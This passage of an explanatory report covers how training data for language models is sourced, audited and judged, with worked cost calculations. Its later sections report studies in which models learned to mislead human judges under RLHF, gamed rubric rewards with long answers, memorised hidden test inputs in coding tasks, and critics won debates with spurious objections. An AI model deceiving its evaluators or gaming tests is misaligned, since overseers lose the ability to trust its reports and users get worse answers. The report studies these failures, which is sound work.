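score = a₀ + a₁ log n.

On such a curve, each doubling of the data gives the same gain, so each extra example adds less than the one before. The researchers added 200 human examples and used the curve to find how many machine-written ones would have given the same gain. The last column shows this number divided by 200, which is the average number of machine-written examples needed to match one human example. If a human example costs less than that many machine-written ones, human examples are the cheaper way to get the gain.

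| Dataset | Machine-written examples worth 200 human ones (median) | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

Ashok and May give a price ratio of 73 for WANLI, but their sentence reverses the two prices. At the German study's prices, a crowd-labelled sentence costs as much as 220 from the self-hosted model, so machine data would be cheaper for all four datasets. A crowd-labelled sentence costs about 1.5 times as much as one from GPT-5.2 Pro, so human data would be cheaper than that model's data for every dataset except FEVER. These comparisons are rough because writing a question takes longer than labelling a sentence. The curve is also based on the assumption that machine data keeps helping at sizes nobody tested, and Ashok and May advise against taking the largest figures literally.

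The human examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, so they may have helped partly by showing the model each dataset's conventions. For instance, machine-written answers were longer than human ones, and the main measure for question answering gives higher scores to answers that share more wording with a human answer. But conventions don't fully explain the benefit, because Ashok and May also found declines with other measures, and when they trained on some claim-checking datasets and tested on another. A few hundred human examples are worth buying in any case, because the developer also needs some for testing.

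### Sending the hard items to people

A developer can have a model label every item, then send people the ones it labels with the least confidence rather than a random selection. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) call this uncertainty sampling in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers. In active learning, the developer repeats this process in batches and retrains the model after each batch.

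Suppose a model labels 10,000 items and gets 800 wrong, and 480 of those mistakes are among the 2,000 items it labeled with the lowest confidence. If people review these 2,000 items and correct 90% of the mistakes in them, they remove 432. A random 2,000 items would contain about 160 mistakes, so the same amount of reviewing would remove only about 144.

The advantage depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. Disagreement between Gemma's runs would have been a poor signal on the hard restaurant subtask, because the runs mostly agreed on wrong labels as well as right ones. Uncertainty would hardly have flagged the Arabic translations either, since the models consistently scored them highly. After routing, the remaining errors are mostly ones the model makes confidently. They are also more likely to be shared errors, which do more damage in training than scattered ones.

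There is little direct evidence on how much routing saves. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan in which leaving out translations that a model judged free of errors cut the annotation budget by 24%. But Almaghout and colleagues' own results show that this approach depends heavily on the model. On recent translations, two people's choices of error-free passages overlapped with an F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.37 between Gemini and people and only 0.05 between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. Developers who skip these passages should still have people check a random few of them.

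### People defer to suggested labels

One way to combine human and machine labelling is to show annotators a model's label and ask them to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the labels. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, some without help and others with suggestions from GPT-4.

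Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, whether or not they were told the suggestions came from AI. The number of excerpts given one label, for people who based their decision on data, rose from 4 to 19. Annotators also took longer with suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

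The topic has no answer key, and unassisted crowdworkers often disagreed with each other, so some of the changed labels may be improvements. But labels made with GPT-4's suggestions are useless for testing GPT-4. The same model had an F1 of 0.47 when measured against the majority label of unassisted crowdworkers, and 0.79 when measured against the majority label of those who had seen its suggestions. Agreement among the assisted crowdworkers is equally misleading, because they all saw the same suggestions.

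Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known answers, in which 2,784 people checked suggested figures for companies' greenhouse-gas emissions against tables from the companies' reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions, presented them as AI output and planted errors in some. Reviewers caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the task's rules to recognise. In one table, a correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting distinction, and only 21% of reviewers accepted it.

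A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no difference. Reviewers made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion. People with a more negative view of AI were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so we can't tell how many errors people missed because they deferred to the suggestions and how many because the rules were hard. Schroeder and colleagues included a control group that worked without suggestions, and their result makes it likely that deference is part of the explanation.

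Suggestions may do less harm when annotators know the field. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Riley and colleagues in which people revised automatic error marks in translations. The revisers found errors they would otherwise have missed and took up to 12% less time. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, annotators with AI help marked 1.6 errors per passage instead of 0.5. Some of those marks could be false suggestions that they accepted, so the higher count doesn't prove that their labels were better.

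### Auditing machine labels

A developer with a large set of machine labels can estimate the error rate from a small random sample. Suppose experts check 400 labels and find 32 wrong, or 8%. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √( 0.08 × 0.92 / 400 ) = 0.027,

so the true rate is probably within about 2.7 percentage points of 8%, between 5.3% and 10.7%. The size of the full dataset hardly affects this as long as the sample is a small part of it. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

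The margin of error covers only chance in which items were sampled, not the experts' mistakes. Suppose the experts see each machine label and, like Beck and colleagues' reviewers, catch about 80% of the simple errors but 31% of those that depend on the rules. If half the errors are of each type, the experts catch about 55% of them, so finding 8% of the labels wrong would mean that about 14% are. The experts should therefore label the 400 items without seeing the machine's labels, then recheck the items where their labels differ from the machine's.

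An audit of this size gives little information about small groups. If 40 of the 400 items are in Portuguese and none of them is wrong, the true error rate for Portuguese could still be about 7%. The experts should also record the type of each mistake, because 32 cases of the same misread rule will teach the model that misreading, while 32 unrelated slips will mostly weaken what it learns.

### Spending a fixed budget

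The audit also shows where to spend the rest of the money. If a share e of the labels in some group is wrong, and a reviewer who costs c per item corrects a share a of the wrong labels and spoils a share b of the right ones, then removing one error costs

c / ( e·a − (1 − e)·b ).

If the bottom of the fraction is negative, review makes the labels worse.

Suppose a developer has $3,000 and 10,000 items to label. Experts at $3 an item could label 1,000 of them, and crowdworkers could label about 5,450 at the German study's price. A self-hosted model can label all of them for $25. Experts then audit 400 of the model's labels for $1,200 and find 32 errors. Half of the errors are among the 40 audited items that depend on a particular rule, an error rate of 40%. The other 16 are among the remaining 360 items, a rate of 4.4%. The table gives the cost of removing one error from each group, with assumed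 rates for the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Price per item | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Rule-based items | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $3.00 | 95% | 1% | $8 | $92 |
| Three crowdworkers | $0.55 | 60% | 10% | $3 | Review does harm |

The remaining $1,775 pays for 591 expert reviews. Using them on the rule-based items removes about 221 errors. This, together with correcting the 32 errors found in the audit, lowers the error rate from 8% to about 5.5%. The same number of reviews assigned at random would lower it only to 7.3%.

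Crowdworkers look cheaper than experts for the rule-based items if they catch 60% of the errors. If they catch only 31%, the rate Beck and colleagues found for such errors, they would cost about $9 per error removed, slightly more than the experts, and leave most of the errors in place. On the other items, they would introduce more errors than they fixed.

For a fixed budget, this gives the following rule:

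1. Have a few hundred random items labelled by the best annotators available, without showing them any suggestions.
2. Have each cheap source label the same items, and compare the results by type of item.
3. Use the cheapest source that is accurate enough for each type.
4. Spend what is left on the type where removing an error costs least, and check the first 50 or so reviews to see whether the error rate is as high as the audit suggested.

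The last check matters because 16 errors in 40 items gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, 40% plus or minus about 15 points. That estimate is probably also too high if the developer picked this type of item as the worst of many. If most labels for a type turn out to be wrong, rewriting the guidelines or the prompt and relabelling the items will usually cost less than correcting them one by one.

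A developer could also delete the 369 rule-based items that nobody has reviewed. In the example, this would lower the error rate to about 4%, but the model would be trained on fewer of the hardest cases. The developer can't estimate the final error rate from the 591 reviewed items, because it chose them for their difficulty. The estimate requires a new random sample, paid for from the same $3,000.

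## What the source of the data says about how far to trust the model

A company that says practising doctors made the training data for its medical chatbot invites buyers to infer that the chatbot gives sound medical advice. That inference has four steps, and the advice can be bad if any of them fails:

1. The doctors' answers and judgements were right.
2. Their examples covered the situation the user is in.
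3. The model learned the rule the doctors had in mind, rather than another rule that fits the same examples.
4. The tests that seem to confirm this are independent of the training data.

The doctors' qualifications matter mainly for the first step, and even there they don't ensure consistent labels. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Psychiatrists' labels can therefore be fairly consistent for one condition and very inconsistent for another.

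The fourth step can fail when the same people wrote the training and test items, as in the section on researchers, or when someone built the test from training data. Röttger and colleagues note that QHarm, a safety test, takes all its prompts from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH comparisons. Developers also use HH for preference training, so a model may have already trained on the questions in QHarm.

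### Coverage

Good data from cardiologists can teach a model a lot about chest pain but very little about a baby's rash. Some habits carry over, such as sending urgent cases to hospital, but the right dose of a skin cream can't be worked out from facts about the heart. Similarly, a model that handles overdoses well in English may not recognise a Portuguese brand name or a slang word for a symptom.

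If the training data covers a share c of users' questions, the model's overall accuracy is

c × (accuracy on covered questions) + (1 − c) × (accuracy on the rest).

A model might be right on 98% of the questions its training data covers and 60% of the others. It would then be right 94.2% of the time in a clinic where the data covers 90% of questions, but 79% of the time in a clinic where the data covers half. A test limited to the covered topics would give a score of 98% for both clinics.

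Changing the kind of question can reverse a result, even within the same subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did on two tests per subject after fine-tuning on example answers. In each subject, one test asks for written answers (ResearchQA or HealthBench) and the other is multiple-choice (GPQA-Diamond or MedQA).

| Subject and test | Before | After |
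|---|---|---|
| Science: ResearchQA | 55.9 | 67.4 |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 42.9 | 31.0 |
| Medicine: HealthBench | 31.4 | 40.4 |
| Medicine: MedQA | 69.0 | 67.8 |

A developer who had run only ResearchQA would have reported a clear gain in science. The model may have learned to write fuller answers without learning any more science, which would raise its score on ResearchQA but not on the other test. The experiment didn't vary the specialty or the language, so it doesn't show how much worse a model does when either changes.

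Outsiders have few datasets for checking a model's safety in languages other than English. Of the 144 open safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 113 are only in English. All but one of the 144 together cover 31 languages. The exception covers 106, but it was machine-translated from English, so its prompts still reflect the dangers that English speakers thought of.

### When persuading is easier than being right

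The third step depends on the judge, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.72. If the model learned to solve another 5% of the questions, the reward would rise by about 0.02. If it instead learned to make its wrong answers convincing enough that the judge accepted 70% of them, the reward would rise by 0.10.

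If a judge accepts only 5% of wrong answers, or 10% of convincing wrong ones, a model would gain about twice as much approval by solving more questions as by being more persuasive. A judge's reliability depends on how well the judge can check this kind of answer in the time available, so an expert with three minutes may be less reliable than a student with an hour.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to measure the effect on real people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Its reward came either from a model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments or from one trained on general chatbot preferences. In the other task, a coding model of similar size wrote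 programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

They then had people judge answers from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each argument, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

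| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct. The trained models defended wrong choices with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and wrote tangled programs that passed the students' own tests. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on whether answers were actually correct misled people far less.

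The evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary preference training teaches models to deceive is weaker than it looked, though researchers have often cited it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. They estimate that this left 86–88% of the questions with no answer in the text the model received. The reward models received none of the passage.

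Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the cuts alone can't explain that pattern. The researchers didn't repeat the human study or the task-specific setting.

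Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the judge because people in a hurry can't check a long text either. This is a fair defence of using a weak judge, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model being trained, which could then earn reward only by sounding right.

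The programming result has held up better. The code cut about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. They also accept the general danger, which GPT-4o's flattery of real users had shown.

### High rubric scores and worse answers

Judges with a rubric can prefer a model that judges without one rate as less factually correct, even though a rubric specifies what to look for and should make empty persuasion harder. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the medical experiment mentioned earlier. Judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while those who didn't see it mostly preferred the untrained model's. In ratings made without the rubric on seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points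 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The way the rubrics were weighted may explain why. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether the content was true or on leaving something out. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. Rubric writers can list what a good answer contains much more easily than every way it could go wrong. HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, is less imbalanced, with corresponding shares of 76% and 22.5%.

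*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some reason to doubt that expert rubrics would catch the problem with training a model on machine-generated ones. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics from RubricHub, which generates them automatically, and scored it on two sets of physicians' criteria from HealthBench. Its score on the criteria written for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the consensus criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria.

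The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see how the changes affected the reward from the rubric. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless, risky test did not lower it.

They attribute the loss to adding up points, while Mahmoud and colleagues think it comes from what the rubrics leave out. Both explanations seem to be partly right, since grouping the same criteria and requiring an answer to satisfy each group as a whole recovered about a third of the loss.

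The paracetamol rubric in the section on experts shows how grouping works. Answer D told the parent to make the child vomit and still tied with C, which was short but safe. Suppose the call to a poison line and the rule against vomiting form one group, worth 18 points, and the other three criteria form a second group, worth 10. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. C now scores 18/28, or 0.64, and D scores 10/28, or 0.36. Grouping loses some detail, because A, which also explains the danger to the liver, no longer beats C.

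With grouping and a clause added to each group naming a way to fail it, the trained model scored 35.0 on the case criteria and 36.8 on the consensus criteria. The second score is still well below the untrained model's, though that model scored well partly by giving cautious answers that left most of the case criteria unmet. A language model did all this scoring, so clinicians still need to confirm the loss. The problem also varies by subject. Two judge models that saw no rubric mostly preferred the trained model's answers for writing and dialogue, but they contradicted each other on science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

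Other studies have also found that rubric scores can diverge from quality. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores for some qualities fall as the total rises, and they propose making answers compete on each quality separately. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent quality score rose and then fell while the rubric score kept improving. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that a fixed template is a less reliable way to score well.

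### Code that passes its tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, such as a database's commands for joining and grouping tables. Hidden tests combined these features in ways the written specification already required.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates reached 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had just memorised the test inputs. More often, features worked alone but not together. The researchers count the whole gap as gaming, though some of it probably comes from agents failing to finish hard tasks. Stronger models had smaller gaps,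 and giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close them.

Tests can also miss much of what matters even when nobody games them. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents without knowing who had written them. Most had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed human changes that the projects had already accepted, and rejected about a third of them. After METR adjusted for this strictness, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests still weren't good enough to accept.

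Some had only poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. No agent had a chance to revise its work, so later agents that respond to comments may do better.

One remedy is to combine the two kinds of check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, grades code with hidden tests and a rubric that maintainers wrote. Tests also need checking in case they are too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that a test from a project's own history can have this fault because it was written to check one particular change.

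### Better judges, and judges with help

A better judge reduces gaming considerably. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria, and their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. That difference grew during training, and by the end most of the weak judge's new credits were wrong, while the strong judge's share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge also cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

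Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger model to use as a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can help a weaker judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. Flash Lite could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, which criticized each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it.

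| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads the critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic helped more later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, but adding the critic held accuracy steady for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training at that point.

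The critic can also game the judge. In early trials without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. They also mention concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to win with spurious objections. In mathematics, a critic can point to definite errors, but it is unclear how well critics would work for medical advice, where an objection may itself be a matter of opinion.

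*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which human raters with a critique model caught more bugs in code than raters working alone. This result is more encouraging than those for annotators who saw suggested labels. A critique may help more because it gives people something specific to check, while they can simply accept a suggested label.

### What outsiders can find out

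An outsider checking the four steps would need to know who produced the prompts, answers and judgements, how often the judges agreed, and which tests the developer kept out of training. Ai2 published enough about Olmo 3 for readers to learn much of this, including the fact that nobody judged the Qwen preference pairs. Such openness is unusual. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on learning from human feedback, most of which gave no agreement figures in their methods. Röttger and colleagues reviewed safety datasets and found 15 that didn't specify a licence.

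The EU's AI Act requires less detail but applies to far more developers. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary describes public and private datasets, lists all the large public ones and includes details about removing illegal content. Providers may add more information.

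The FAQ stresses how the EU summary helps copyright holders, who mainly need to know whether a developer used their work. A patient would want to know whether a pharmacist approved a drug dose, and a description of datasets can omit that. An Olmo-style record provides more of the information needed to judge reliability, but the EU summary has the advantage of being compulsory.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the obligations of providers of the most advanced models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same date for providers of general-purpose models more broadly. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

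Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, published an audit, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The group had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 more models should have had one. If each summary covers one model, about a third of the expected summaries were missing. The group called its analysis preliminary.

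Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy, because they spend heavily on expert rubrics and a rival who knew which instructions had worked could copy them cheaply. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* notes that the Commission's template takes account of trade secrets and confidential business information. There is also good reason to keep test questions private, since published ones can end up in training data and stop being an independent check. Neither reason applies much to agreement rates or to the share of answers that models wrote, and publishing those figures would probably help buyers a lot and rivals very little.

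### What a record of the source can support

Some claims about a model are really about its training data, and good records of that data can largely settle them. Tests are needed for claims about the model's behaviour, though testers can use the records to decide where to look.

| Claim | What good records can show | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had permission to use the data | Licences and consent | Nothing about behaviour |
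| The test questions were new to the model | Every earlier dataset that went into training | Scores on freshly written questions |
| The training answers are right | Who wrote and checked them | A random sample, which experts answer again without seeing the originals |
| The model gives safe advice on doses | Whether it had suitable examples | New cases, judged by pharmacists who don't use the training rubric |
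| It does so in Portuguese | Whether it had Portuguese examples | Cases written by Portuguese speakers |
| It has no hidden trait from its teacher | Which model was the teacher | Questions about the trait in many settings |

Records of how training data was made are more useful for finding reasons to doubt a model than for removing them. A buyer who learns that a weak model graded the medical answers against an additive rubric knows to check for long replies that bury the urgent advice. Learning that doctors wrote the rubric doesn't rule out this fault.

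Direct tests also have limits. If a model makes no serious mistakes in n independent cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that upper limit is about 1%. A health service that uses the model to answer 50,000 questions a month could therefore make about 500 serious mistakes a month, or more if patients ask about things the 300 cases didn't cover.
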